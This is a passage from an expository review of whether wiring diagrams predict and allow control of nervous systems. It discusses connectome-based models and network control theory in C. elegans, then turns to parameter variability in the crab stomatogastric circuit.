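Matthew Creamer, Andrew Leifer and Jonathan Pillow of Princeton University used the stimulation data to build another model, which they describe in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* (2024). Leifer had also led the stimulation experiments. Their model is a noisy linear system, which in its general form is

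x(t + 1) = A x(t) + u(t) + noise

Here x lists the activity of every neuron at one moment, u is the outside stimulation, and the matrix A holds the weight of each neuron's effect on every other. The researchers set a weight to zero wherever the connectome shows no connection and fitted the remaining weights to the recordings.

Such a model can explain responses between neurons with no direct connection. Suppose P excites Q with a weight of 0.5, and Q excites R with a weight of 0.4. A pulse of size 1 in P produces 0.5 in Q after one step and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 in R after two. Suppose P also excites S with a weight of 0.5, and S inhibits R with a weight of −0.4. R then receives 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 and does not respond. Two paths lead from P to R, but whether they cancel or add up depends on the weights.

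Creamer and his colleagues stimulated neurons in the model and compared the results with measurements from worms they had not used to fit it. Worms respond differently from one another and from trial to trial, so one set of measurements predicts another only imperfectly. The model predicted the responses 92% as well as a second set of measurements would. If two sets of measurements correlated at 0.5, for instance, the model's predictions would correlate with them at 0.46.

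The researchers also tested how much the wiring contributed. The model did much worse when they shuffled the connections while keeping the same number of them, and its predictions did not improve when they allowed connections that the connectome lacks. In *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024) report that the connectome contains only 3,250 of the 35,156 possible one-way connections among the 188 neurons in the head. The wiring therefore rules out about 91% of the weights that a modeller would otherwise have to estimate.

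The success of this model is compatible with the failure of the earlier one. Randi and colleagues showed that the wiring, with standard assumptions about everything else, does not predict how signals spread. Creamer and colleagues showed that the wiring is a very useful constraint when combined with measurements from stimulated animals. Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024), in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, propose a similar combination for the fruit fly, in which the connectome supplies the possible paths and experiments supply their strengths.

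Fitting the weights is not the whole explanation, because Randi and colleagues also fitted them and still found poor agreement. However, their fit relied on simplifying assumptions, and wrong ones about timing or other properties could have kept the agreement low. The scores also measure different things, because random variation in the measurements lowers R², while the 92% figure measures the model's performance relative to the best that variation allows.

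It is less clear how the new model fits with the evidence for wireless signals. If extra connections do not improve the model, wireless signals may make up only a small share of the total. Creamer told The Transmitter that these signals may still be very important for particular connections, and that differences between worms could hide some of them. Alternatively, the fitting procedure may reproduce the effect of a wireless signal by adjusting the weights along a wired path, in which case the model would predict the response correctly but give the wrong cause.

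This would matter to anyone trying to control the worm. Suppose the model explains a response in R by a path from P through Q. An experimenter who wanted to stop the response might destroy Q, but if P actually signals R with a neuropeptide, R would keep responding. Stimulating P alone cannot distinguish the two explanations, but stimulating it after destroying Q could. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist who did not take part in the work, suggested testing the model on a part of the nervous system with well-understood pathways, such as the senses.

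### Different modules and different hubs

The wiring and the functional connections might share a broad organisation even if individual connections do not predict individual responses. Dvali, Leifer and colleagues tested this by comparing the connectome of the head with the map of functional connections, using a statistical method that groups neurons with similar patterns of connection into modules. They found 20 modules in the wiring and six in the functional connections.

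The two sets of modules overlapped little, scoring 0.105 on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 means identical groupings. The overlap was even lower when the researchers forced the method to find the same number of modules in both networks. The clear exception was the pharynx, the worm's throat, whose neurons formed a module in both networks, possibly because it has only two synaptic connections to the rest of the nervous system. Even so, it had many more functional connections to other modules than expected from its wiring.

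The functional network and the wiring also differ in their hubs, the small set of highly connected neurons that connect densely to one another. Dvali and colleagues found 16 hubs among the functional connections, and only two of them, the left and right AVE neurons, were also hubs in the wiring. Across all neurons, a neuron's number of wired connections correlated only weakly with its number of functional ones (r = 0.22). An experimenter who used the wiring diagram to pick the most influential neurons would therefore miss most of the signalling hubs.

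The exact list of signalling hubs is uncertain because Randi and colleagues recorded some neurons much more often than others. The number of functional connections found for a neuron correlated strongly with how often they had observed it (r = 0.71). However, Dvali and colleagues found that the hubs had more functional connections than the extra observations could explain. The two networks also differed when the researchers used stricter criteria for counting connections.

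None of this contradicts the model that Creamer and his colleagues fitted. A signal that passes through several neurons can connect cells in different modules, so a functional map can look quite unlike the wiring that produces it. Responses therefore cannot be predicted from the clusters and hubs in the wiring diagram without calculating how signals travel.

### Would a fuller description be enough?

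A supporter of mapping could reply that the 1986 diagram failed at prediction only because it was incomplete. Much of the evidence fits this view. The measured signals matched the wiring better when Randi and colleagues fitted the missing signs and strengths of the connections, and also in worms that lacked one kind of wireless signal. The later model predicted the responses almost as well as their variability allowed.

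Haspel and colleagues likewise think the main obstacle to simulating the worm has been a lack of suitable data. They propose to activate every neuron, alone and in groups, while recording all the others. One setup running continuously could test about 50,000 worms a year, and they consider this clearly sufficient to measure the effects for all of the roughly 90,000 pairs of neurons. They would combine data from many worms, although worms differ in their wiring and researchers disagree about how much this matters.

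How useful such data would be for control depends on whether the effects of different neurons add up. In a linear system they do, so measuring the response to each of the 302 neurons alone would be enough to predict the response to any combination. In a nonlinear system, two neurons might have no effect separately and a large effect together. Randi and colleagues activated one neuron at a time, and they say that finding such interactions requires stimulating several at once. A linear model worked well on their data, which is encouraging, but the pulses were meant to evoke only modest responses, and many nonlinear systems behave almost linearly when the disturbances are small.

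At one pulse every 30 seconds, a setup that never stopped would deliver about a million pulses a year, enough to test every pair of neurons 23 times. There are about 4.5 million combinations of three neurons, and testing each once would take more than four years. If the worm's neurons interact strongly, experimenters will need a model that predicts the effects of untested combinations from those of tested ones.

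If a complete description includes measured responses, it already lists the effects of activating each neuron, so predicting those effects only requires looking them up. It supports the inference from description to control only if it also predicts results that are not on the list. Creamer and his colleagues showed that their model works in new worms, but they tested it with the same kind of intervention they had used to fit it.

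The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* proposes a more direct test of the inference. Researchers would map the molecules, wiring and activity of the same worms, because existing datasets come from different animals and are hard to combine. They would then use experiments or computer models to work out what each molecule does, and build a simulation of each neuron from its parts. They could check the simulation by removing an ion channel from the model and editing the matching gene in a living worm. If the simulation correctly predicted the edit's effect, that would be strong evidence that the behavior of the whole can be worked out from a description of its parts.

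So far this is a plan. The article argues that the tools for it now exist but acknowledges that biologists may not yet have discovered all the relevant molecules. A more modest step is to make better use of existing data. Simeon, Kashyap and colleagues (2025), in *Homogenized C. elegans Neural Activity and Connectivity Data*, converted recordings and wiring data into a common format so that modellers can combine them more easily.

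### Still worms and moving worms

Even an excellent model of these experiments might fail in a freely moving worm. Randi and colleagues held their animals still, and the genetic changes had left the strain in poor health. Untreated worms of this strain crawled at an average of 0.03 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms, and the drug that switched on the light-sensitive proteins slowed them to 0.02. In *Reading the mind of the worm*, an earlier study from Princeton, Scholz, Linder and colleagues found that a worm's brain-wide activity differed greatly depending on whether it was moving or held still.

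In *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans*, Atanas, Kim and colleagues (2023) recorded brain activity together with behaviour and found that some neurons represent different aspects of behaviour depending on the worm's state. Worms can also learn within a minute, so *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* (2025) argues that functional maps averaged over many trials can show what a network generally does, but not how behaviour changes over seconds or minutes.

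Morrison and Young (2025), in *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, built a model closer to behaviour. It simulates 15 neurons associated with forward and backward crawling and takes the recorded activity of 112 others as input. Morrison and Young took the synapses from the connectome and estimated their signs and strengths from 22 recordings. The model reproduces the irregular switching between activity for forward and backward movement. In the model, some input neurons strongly influence these switches, which makes them plausible targets for steering a worm. However, the recordings were passive, so experimenters would have to stimulate these neurons to find out whether they cause the switches.

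These studies reach the first of the four steps from description to control and part of the second. Creamer and his colleagues can simulate neural activity in the worm's head and predict how that activity responds to a pulse in a single neuron. Their model does not include a body, so it does not predict what the worm will do, and they did not use it to search for a pulse that would produce a chosen behaviour.

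Randi and colleagues did produce two movements with light. Pulses to a neuron called M1 made the throat muscles contract, and light on freely moving worms with the light-sensitive proteins in their AVA neurons made them reverse more often. Earlier research had already linked M1 and AVA to these movements, so the researchers did not need the new map to choose either target. They were using the movements to check that their method worked.

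## Control theory applied to the nematode's wiring

The worm's wiring diagram, combined with standard assumptions about everything else, did not predict how signals spread through its head. Some researchers have applied the same diagram to a less demanding question from control theory, the branch of mathematics and engineering used to design aircraft and robots. They ask which states someone could drive the network into by acting on a few of its parts. Part of the answer depends only on which connections exist, so a wiring diagram might be enough to work out that part.

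### A test for controllability

Liu and Barabási (2015), in *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, start from a linear model similar to the one that Creamer and his colleagues fitted to the worm:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

y = Cx

As before, x is the neurons' activity, A is their effects on one another, and u is the outside input. Here A also includes the rate at which each neuron's activity decays. The term dx/dt is how fast x is changing. B shows which neurons receive the input and how strongly. C picks out the parts the experimenter cares about, such as muscles, and y is their activity.

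In the 1960s the engineer Rudolf Kalman found a test for whether a system is controllable, meaning that suitable inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. For a network of N neurons, the test places B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aᴺ⁻¹B side by side in one matrix. Roughly, B shows where the inputs act directly, AB where their effects arrive after one connection, and A²B where they arrive after two. The rank of the matrix is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others. The network is controllable exactly when the rank is N.

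Suppose an experimenter drives neuron 1, which excites neurons 2 and 3 equally, and all three decay at the same rate:

x₁′ = −x₁ + u

x₂′ = x₁ − x₂

x₃′ = x₁ − x₃

The prime marks a rate of change. The three columns are

B = (1, 0, 0)

AB = (−1, 1, 1)

A²B = (1, −2, −2)

The last two entries are equal in every column, so the rank is only 2. Subtracting the third equation from the second shows that the difference x₂ − x₃ changes at the rate −(x₂ − x₃), which does not depend on u. If the two neurons start out equal, they stay equal whatever the experimenter does. The experimenter knows every connection, weight and decay rate, and could simulate the network perfectly, but still cannot make neurons 2 and 3 differ. Only a second input, attached to one of those two neurons, would make that possible.

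If neuron 3 decays at rate 2, so that x₃′ = x₁ − 2x₃, the last column becomes (1, −2, −3) and the rank rises to 3. The experimenter can use the difference in timing. After a pulse, for example, neuron 3 falls faster than neuron 2, which leaves neuron 2 higher.

### The energy needed for control

Kalman's test only answers yes or no, as *Optimal Sensor and Actuator Placement in Complex Dynamical Networks* (2013) points out. It can therefore class a network as controllable when controlling it would be hopeless in practice. Suppose neuron 3 decays at the rate 1 + ε, where ε is small. The last column is then (1, −2, −2 − ε), and the rank is 3 however small ε is. If d is the difference x₂ − x₃, the equations give

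d′ = −d + εx₃

The input u can affect d only through the term εx₃. To produce a given difference in a given time, the experimenter has to increase both x₃ and u in proportion to 1/ε. Liu and Barabási define control energy as the squared input added up over time, so the energy grows roughly as 1/ε².

For this network, the least energy that can separate the two neurons by one unit, starting from rest and with unlimited time, is

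4(1 + ε)(2 + ε)² / (ε²(3 + ε))

This comes to 18 when ε is 1, about 626 when ε is 0.1 and about 54,000 when ε is 0.01. Raising neuron 2 by one unit, regardless of what happens to neuron 3, takes only 4. A living neuron would reach the limits of its activity long before the experimenter could apply the larger inputs, and the linear model would no longer be accurate.

Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues (2015), in *Spectrum of controlling and observing complex networks*, found that the energy needed to push a network in different directions also depends strongly on how many of its nodes receive an input. The energy requirement stays feasible if every node receives one, which in an animal would mean having a separate way to stimulate each neuron.

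### What the connections alone can settle

Kalman's test needs numbers for A and B, and nobody has these for the whole worm. Structural controllability, which C.-T. Lin introduced in the 1970s, gets round this by asking only which connections exist. It treats each entry of A and B as either zero or a number free to take any value. A network is structurally controllable if at least one choice of the free numbers passes Kalman's test. If one choice passes, almost all of them do, because failure requires an exact coincidence. For example, take the three-neuron network without decay and let neurons 2 and 3 also affect each other. One input to neuron 1 then controls all three neurons unless

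a₃₂a₂₁² = a₂₃a₃₁²

where a₃₂ is the effect of neuron 2 on neuron 3, and so on. Four equal weights satisfy this equation, but a slight change to any one of them breaks it.

Lin showed that a network can fail the structural test in two ways. Either a neuron cannot be reached from any input, or a group of neurons receives connections from fewer sources than it has members, as when neuron 1 alone feeds neurons 2 and 3. A decay rate shared by all the neurons does not change the rank, so it can be left out of this analysis.

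Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, used this approach to find the smallest set of "driver nodes" needed to control an entire network. The size of the set depends mainly on how many connections each node has, and the drivers tend not to be the most connected nodes. Badhwar and Bagler (2015), in *Control of Neuronal Network in Caenorhabditis elegans*, applied the method to 297 of the worm's neurons and found that 16.5% of these neurons, or about 49, were drivers, compared with 0.3% in a random network. The drivers included almost 30% of the motor neurons but only about 1% of the sensory neurons.

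This result is of little help to anyone who wants to steer a worm. It describes control over every possible pattern of activity, including many patterns that worms don't need, and this control requires dozens of separate signals, mostly into motor neurons. Badhwar and Bagler acknowledge that it is unclear exactly what the driver neurons control.

### Predictions about touch and movement

In *Network control principles predict neuron function in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome*, Yan, Vértes and colleagues (2017) analyzed a network of 279 neurons, wired as in the map that Varshney and colleagues published in 2011, and 552 junctions from motor neurons to muscles. They took the neurons that sense gentle touch as the inputs and the 95 body-wall muscles as the outputs, and calculated that the inputs could control 89 of the muscles independently.

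In principle, a few touch neurons could control 89 muscles independently with perfectly timed signals, because the signals reach the muscles by paths of different lengths. For example, in a chain where neuron 1 excites neuron 2 and neuron 2 excites neuron 3, a single varying input to neuron 1 can set all three to chosen values at a chosen moment, because neuron 3 is still responding to what the input did earlier. The worm does not need to move each muscle separately.

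Yan and colleagues then deleted each of 103 classes of neuron from the network in turn and repeated the calculation. Only nine deletions changed the result. Earlier experiments had already linked eight of those classes to movement. The ninth was PDB, a single motor neuron in the tail that nobody had linked to movement before.

PDB matters because it is part of a bottleneck. Signals from the front touch neurons reach seven muscles near the tail through only five motor neurons, including PDB, so at most five of the muscles can move independently. Without PDB, at most four can. Signals would still reach all seven muscles, so tracing paths through the wiring diagram would not reveal PDB's importance.

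The model also gave different predictions for neurons of the same class. The worm has six DD motor neurons, which biologists thought had broadly similar connections. Yan and colleagues predicted that killing any one of DD04, DD05 or DD06 would impair movement, but that killing DD01, DD02 or DD03 alone would not. Towards the rear, 15 muscles depend on 13 motor neurons, so losing one neuron reduces the number of independently controllable muscles from 13 to 12. Another 16 muscles receive signals through 27 neurons, so losing one of those neurons has no such effect.

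### Killing the predicted neurons

The researchers killed the chosen neurons in young worms with a laser and filmed the worms as adults. For comparison, they used worms handled the same way but without the laser. *Recordings of Caenorhabditis elegans locomotor behaviour following targeted ablation of single motorneurons* (Chew, Walker and colleagues, 2017) describes the films, which lasted 15 minutes per worm.

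Worms usually make their deepest turns towards the belly. *Caenorhabditis elegans and the network control framework* (Towlson, Vértes and colleagues, 2018) reports that 86% of deep turns in intact worms went this way, compared with 66% in worms without PDB. The original article gives 81.9% and 63.8%. Losing PDB therefore weakened the bias by 18 or 20 percentage points, depending on the source, but did not abolish it.

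The predictions about DD neurons were also correct. Worms without DD04 or DD05 moved their tails less than intact worms did, while worms without DD02 or DD03 showed no significant difference. The researchers did not kill DD01 or DD06. Tossing a coin for each of the four neurons would give four correct predictions one time in 16.

This is good evidence that the wiring contains usable information about which neurons matter, but the test was limited. The model concerns responses to touch, whereas the filmed worms were moving about on food without anyone touching them. Some comparisons were small, with 18 worms lacking DD04 and 21 lacking DD03. The model also predicted only that losing PDB would affect movement, not that the worms would turn towards their backs more often. Towlson and colleagues say that the method does not identify a neuron's precise role.

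The method also misses neurons whose loss clearly affects movement. Towlson and colleagues name two, SMB and RIV. Killing RIV has a similar effect to killing PDB. Biologists had expected this because RIV makes many synapses onto muscles on the belly side of the head. Experimenters can therefore use the model's list to find candidates, but neurons missing from it may still be important.

### Errors in the wiring data

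Since the wiring data contain mistakes and gaps, Yan and colleagues checked whether their predictions still held when the network was changed. They deleted weak connections, added new ones or rewired existing ones at random, changing up to 100 connections and repeating each test 200 times. The predictions for PDB and the seven major classes of motor neuron were robust, but the prediction for AVA, an interneuron involved in backward movement, was less so. Towlson and colleagues later found that the predictions held after 420 weak connections, about 14% of the network, were deleted.

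In the original test, however, the altered connections ran between neurons, and Towlson and colleagues say most of the predictions came from the pattern of connections between neurons and muscles. That pattern is partly guesswork because, outside the head, the mapmakers had no direct record of which neuron contacts which muscle and assumed a connection wherever the positions of the two overlapped.

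In the data that Yan and colleagues used, the neuron PDB connects to two muscles on the belly side. OpenWorm's *PDB*, a reference page based on newer wiring data, lists two muscles on the back among the neuron's five strongest targets. The bottleneck in the 2017 model may therefore not be why losing PDB affects turning, although weaker connections to the belly side might still exist.

### Objections and replies

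Real neurons are nonlinear, but Towlson and colleagues reply that engineers use linear models to control many nonlinear systems. For example, a stick balanced on a palm obeys a nonlinear equation, but near the upright position a linear approximation is accurate and passes Kalman's test. A theorem also establishes that a nonlinear system is controllable along a path of activity if its linear approximation along that path is controllable. Simulations of nonlinear neural networks have agreed with the linear predictions.

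But the theorem works in only one direction. If the linear approximation is not controllable, the nonlinear system may or may not be, as Towlson and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the predictions that losing PDB or DD neurons causes a loss of control. The ablation experiments support these predictions better than the theorem does.

Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011) raised a more serious objection in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*. Liu, Slotine and Barabási had assumed that a node's activity stays constant when nothing acts on it, but in most real networks it decays, at a rate that differs from node to node. If every node has its own decay rate, a single input can make almost any network structurally controllable. Cowan and colleagues consider this mathematically true but useless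 in practice. They think researchers should instead ask whether a network is "almost uncontrollable", like the three-neuron network with a very small ε.

Towlson and colleagues reply that this result requires the same signal to go directly to every node, whereas a touch directly affects only a few sensory neurons. One of the proofs in the paper by Cowan and colleagues does require this, but another needs input only at a smallest set of nodes from which paths lead to all the others. For instance, in the three-neuron example, an input to neuron 1 alone controls the whole network if neurons 2 and 3 decay at different rates.

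Towlson and colleagues reply more convincingly that their predictions do not require every cell to be identical. The predictions also hold if all neurons share one decay rate and all muscles share another. They have not explored the case in which every cell has its own rate, although they call it the most realistic. In that case, the argument of Cowan and colleagues implies that the prediction about PDB would no longer hold, because signals still reach every muscle without PDB and the touch neurons could therefore control all 95 muscles with or without it.

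Control energy may explain why the prediction was right despite its unrealistic assumption. If two muscles can move independently only because of a slight difference in decay rates, moving them separately takes so much energy that the worm may never do it. Treating similar cells as identical could then predict the worm's real abilities better than treating every cell as unique. Checking this explanation would require measured decay rates and connection strengths. The prediction may also have been right by luck, since killing a motor neuron is fairly likely to disturb movement, though the worms that lost DD02 or DD03 seemed unaffected.

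Gap junctions fit the model badly. Yan and colleagues represented each one as a pair of one-way connections, but current through a real gap junction flows in only one direction at a time and tends to make the two cells' voltages more alike. Towlson and colleagues suspect that including gap junctions made the worm look more controllable than it is. When they left the junctions out, they recovered all the original predictions and gained several more. Three more classes of neuron, AVB, PVC and RID, appeared necessary for controlling the muscles, and other researchers had already linked all three to movement. They also identified two neurons with no known role in movement, AVJ and PVR, which experimenters could test.

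The model also leaves out neuromodulators. Towlson and colleagues suggest treating these as extra inputs to the cells that have the right receptors, once a complete enough map exists. The omission makes the success with RID harder to interpret, because Randi and colleagues found that several neurons respond to RID mainly through neuropeptides. RID may therefore affect movement by a route the model omits.

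### Predictions for pairs and for other brains

Losing two neurons can be harmful even when losing either one alone is not. In *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system*, Towlson and Barabási (2020) calculated how deleting each of the 38,781 possible pairs of neurons would affect the touch response. Leaving aside the two rear touch neurons, whose loss removes the input, they found 57 pairs whose deletion reduced control of the muscles even though deleting either neuron alone did not. In one case, two muscles receive signals from only four motor neurons, which probably carry three independent signals. Deleting either VA09 or VA10 leaves at least two independent signals for the two muscles, but deleting both probably leaves only one.

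Of the 3.6 million possible triplets, 46 reduced control when deleted, although deleting any single neuron or pair within them did not. Another 1,381 triplets contained neurons that mattered alone, but deleting all three reduced control by more than the smaller deletions would suggest. Towlson and Barabási did not test any of these combinations by killing the neurons in living worms. If their predictions are right, experimenters looking for individually dispensable neurons whose combined loss is harmful could test about a hundred pairs and triplets instead of millions, much as the wiring diagram narrowed the search for the touch circuit.

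Researchers have also applied control theory to the human brain, using maps much coarser than the worm's. Towlson and colleagues warn that when they searched the worm's whole nervous system for driver nodes, an approach they compare to one used on human brain data, the results were hard to interpret biologically. They made successful predictions only after specifying the inputs and including the muscles as outputs. For larger brains, they recommend similarly precise questions, such as how to steer one region away from epileptic activity.

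### Which neurons matter and how to drive them

Yan and colleagues predicted the effects of untried interventions without simulating the worm. However, the interventions were all ablations, and the predictions covered only whether they would impair movement. Making the worm take a particular turn requires knowing which signals to send, to which neurons and when.

Structural controllability cannot predict whether an input will raise or lower a neuron's activity, because it ignores whether connections are excitatory or inhibitory. In the three-neuron network with decay rates of 1 and 2, changing the connection to neuron 3 from excitatory to inhibitory leaves the rank at 3, so the network is equally controllable either way. But an input that used to raise neuron 3's activity now lowers it. An experimenter who knew only the wiring could not predict which would happen.

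Towlson and colleagues say that the signs of connections matter for controlling the network in specific ways, and that calculating the energy or time required also takes the weights. Yan and colleagues add that working out how to control the muscles requires accounting for the nonlinearity. Towlson and colleagues hoped that recordings of neural activity would eventually supply the weights and perhaps the signs. The model that Creamer and colleagues later fitted to the stimulation experiments estimates both for the head, but it does not include the muscles that Yan and colleagues used as outputs.

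## A crab stomach circuit with known wiring and variable behaviour

Biologists know the worm's wiring, but they have not measured the strengths of most of its connections, and often have not measured their signs. They know much more about the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of 26 to 30 neurons that moves the stomach of crabs and lobsters. Their description covers the identity of each neuron, its connections and their signs, and the main types of ion channel. It does not include how many channels of each type a particular animal has, or the exact strengths of that animal's synapses.

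### Two rhythms from about thirty neurons

*Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits* (Otopalik, Lane and colleagues, 2017) describes the two rhythms that the ganglion produces. The gastric mill rhythm repeats every 5 to 15 seconds and drives chewing inside the stomach. The pyloric rhythm repeats about once a second and moves the chewed food along. Both can continue after researchers remove the ganglion and its nerves from the animal and keep them in cool saline.

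The pyloric rhythm has three phases. A neuron called AB fires in bursts without any input, and two PD neurons burst with it because strong gap junctions connect them. These pacemaker cells inhibit two other types of neuron, LP and PY. When the pacemakers' burst ends, LP and PY rebound, firing because the inhibition has stopped. LP rebounds first, partly because PY receives more of a slow type of inhibition. PY then inhibits LP, which helps end LP's burst, and the pacemakers fire again. All the chemical synapses in this circuit are inhibitory, so the order of firing depends on how quickly each cell recovers.

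This description makes correct predictions. If LP and PY take turns firing because they inhibit each other, blocking that inhibition should make them fire closer together. If the pacemakers set LP's timing through inhibition, LP should stop following their rhythm when all of that inhibition is blocked. Szűcs and Selverston, in *Consistent Dynamics Suggests Tight Regulation of Biophysical Parameters in a Small Network*, used drugs to block the synapses in lobsters and observed both effects.

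### Different rhythms from the same wiring

Neuromodulators reach the ganglion through the blood and through a nerve from other ganglia. Depending on which are present, a neuron may fall silent, join a rhythm or switch from one rhythm to the other, although the wiring stays the same. *Feeding state-specific hormonal tuning of neural circuit modulation* reports that 22 of the 26 neurons in the Jonah crab's ganglion take part in one or both rhythms.

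For *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* (2024), Schneider, Cronin and colleagues recorded the pyloric rhythm in ganglia from 15 Jonah crabs, then cut the nerve that supplies the modulators. The rhythm slowed, and in some crabs it stopped. The researchers then added one, two or three neuropeptides to the saline, keeping the total concentration the same. All three peptides activate the same type of ion channel, but proctolin acts on the pacemakers, LP and most PY neurons, while CCAP and RPCH act only on AB and LP.

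At a total concentration of 30 nanomolar, the mixtures containing CCAP made LP fire more spikes in each burst, while PY's average firing hardly changed. Only the mixture of all three peptides restored the rhythm's frequency to a level statistically similar to the intact system's. The experimenters changed the circuit's output without altering any connections inside the ganglion.

As with the worm's wireless signals, predicting such effects requires knowing which cells have receptors for each peptide. It also requires knowing which modulators are already present, because a circuit can respond differently to the same influence depending on its state.

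### Twenty million versions of one circuit

In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder used a simplified model to test how precisely the circuit's parameters must be set. The model had one neuron for the pacemakers, one for LP and one for all the PY cells, joined by seven synapses. They built five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, with different numbers of ion channels, which gave 150 combinations of neurons. They used five strengths for each of four synapses and six for each of the other three, making 135,000 combinations of synapse strengths. They simulated all 20,250,000 resulting circuits.

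About 4 million circuits, or 20%, fired in the right order. To find the realistic ones, the researchers measured 15 features of each rhythm, such as the length of each burst, and compared them with recordings from 99 lobsters. A circuit passed if every feature was within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total.

The parameters of these realistic circuits varied widely. All 150 combinations of neurons were represented. Six of the seven synapses ranged in strength from zero (no synapse) to the maximum, which was strong enough to hold the receiving cell's voltage almost fixed. Even among circuits that matched to within 10% on all 15 features, most synapses covered the full range. This is degeneracy on a far larger scale than in the 27 models of the worm's steering. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain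 circuit-level properties?* reports a similar result from a simpler type of model, in which seven of the 15 parameters each spanned more than 94% of the allowed range among circuits with closely matched timing.

Still, almost 98% of the simulated circuits failed the test for realism, so the parameters have to suit one another. Some parameters also matter more than others. The synapse from LP to PY was weak in 99.9% of the realistic circuits, as it is in real animals. The speed of the rhythm depended mainly on the pacemaker, so someone who wanted to change it could start there, even without knowing the strengths of an animal's synapses.

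### How much real circuits vary

A simulation can show that very different circuits would work, but not that animals have them. Nowotny, Szűcs and colleagues raised this objection in *Models wagging the dog* and questioned whether a database of models could settle the matter. They concluded that whether real circuits have widely differing parameters was still an open question.

Szűcs and Selverston had tested the idea in lobsters. Suppose a neuron needs 5 units of current to keep firing, and channels A and B together supply 10. In one animal A supplies 8 units and B supplies 2, while in another the amounts are reversed. Both neurons fire normally, but a drug that blocks A leaves the first with 2 units, so it stops firing, while the second has 8 and continues. If lobsters differ in this way, blocking a channel should make their rhythms diverge.

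They found little sign of this. Blocking a potassium current that delays firing sped up the rhythm by 53% on average, with a standard deviation of only 11 percentage points across 12 experiments. It also changed the shape of the PD neurons' bursts in the same way each time. Blocking either of the two main classes of synapse had consistent effects as well, and none of the drugs significantly increased the differences between animals. Szűcs and Selverston concluded that the circuit's parameters are probably under tight control.

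However, the effects were more consistent in direction than in size. Blocking one class of synapse shifted the timing of LP relative to PD by 48% on average, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. The samples were also small (6 to 21 neurons per drug), so the tests could have missed a moderate increase in variation.

Later work suggests an answer between the two positions. For *Probing the Dynamics of Identified Neurons with a Data-Driven Modeling Approach* (2008), Nowotny, Levi and Selverston isolated LP neurons from six lobsters. The average interval between spikes was more than four times as long in one neuron as in another. Yet as they injected more current, all six neurons moved from short bursts to longer ones and eventually to irregular or continuous firing. In a model fitted to one of these neurons, some parameters had to be almost exact, while others could take nearly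 any value.

Good evidence also suggests that the differences between animals are more than measurement error. Schulz, Goaillard and Marder (2006), in *Variable channel expression in identified single and electrically coupled neurons*, measured the expression of ion-channel genes in the two PD neurons of individual crabs. As Otopalik and colleagues describe, the expression of one gene varied three- to fourfold across eight crabs but was closely matched between the two PD neurons of the same crab. Measurement error would have made those two neurons differ as well. The match does not rule out Szűcs and Selverston's earlier suggestion that some variation might reflect a neuron's recent activity, because the two PD neurons fire together.

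Otopalik and colleagues reported that channel genes and the currents the channels can carry vary two- to sixfold in many cell types. Szűcs and Selverston pointed out that measured differences were much smaller than those in the 2004 simulation, where a current could be absent from one circuit and present in another. Real circuits therefore probably vary less than the models, but still too much to treat one crab's circuit as a copy of another's.

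Other species also show differences between individuals, though not always in the same parameters. *Inter- and intra-animal variation in the integrative properties of stellate cells* found that the electrical properties of these cells, which sit in a mammalian brain region involved in navigation, differ from animal to animal. It is unclear whether these differences affect how the brain represents location. In the leech's heartbeat circuit, the synapses vary, but *Synaptic Strengths Dominate Phasing of Motor Circuit* concludes that the neurons' own channels need not vary.

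### Failure under heat and other stress

Hidden differences matter most when conditions change. *Precise Temperature Compensation of Phase in a Rhythmic Motor Pattern* reports that the pyloric rhythm tolerates moderate warming, speeding up between 7°C and 23°C while each neuron keeps its place in the cycle. At higher temperatures the rhythm breaks down, or "crashes" (Marder, Haddad and colleagues, 2015, *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?*).

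The rhythm can break down in many ways. In *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, Gorur-Shandilya, Cronin and colleagues (2022) collected recordings from 426 crabs, some under normal conditions and others during heating, changes in acidity or loss of modulators. They divided the recordings into 94,844 segments of 20 seconds and used machine learning to place similar firing patterns near one another on a map. The 57% of segments with a regular rhythm formed a single region. The rest included segments in which LP skipped cycles, LP fell silent while PD kept bursting, or both neurons fired irregularly.

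Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, argues that crashes reveal parameter differences that stay hidden under milder conditions. *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability in the Balance of Intrinsic and Synaptic Conductances* (Onasch and Gjorgjieva, 2020) supports this with a model. The study simulated 7,690 circuits, each with two neurons that inhibit each other and fire in turn, and raised or lowered the number of channels of one type in small steps. Circuits that had behaved almost identically could respond very differently.

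Differences in parameters may not fully explain the crabs' varied responses, because an animal's history could also affect how it copes. *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness* links the pyloric rhythm's heat tolerance to crustaceans' habitats and the temperatures they are used to. Either way, an intervention that works in one crab may fail in another whose rhythm looks the same. Similarly, in a different invertebrate, *Hidden synaptic differences in a neural circuit underlie differential behavioral susceptibility* traced unequal effects of the same injury to synaptic differences that had not been apparent beforehand.

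These results do not necessarily conflict with the consistent drug effects in lobsters. Szűcs and Selverston blocked one class of channel or synapse at a time, whereas heat alters all of them together, so small differences between animals can add up in more ways. A treatment is therefore more likely to have the same effect in different animals if it has a narrow target and the circuit is not already close to breaking down.

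An experimenter may not need to measure everything to predict how an individual will respond. In Onasch and Gjorgjieva's model, particular combinations of channels predicted the response to a given change even when the remaining parameters were unknown. The same combinations may not predict the response in a crab, whose circuit has more neurons and more types of connection.

### Reducing the differences between animals

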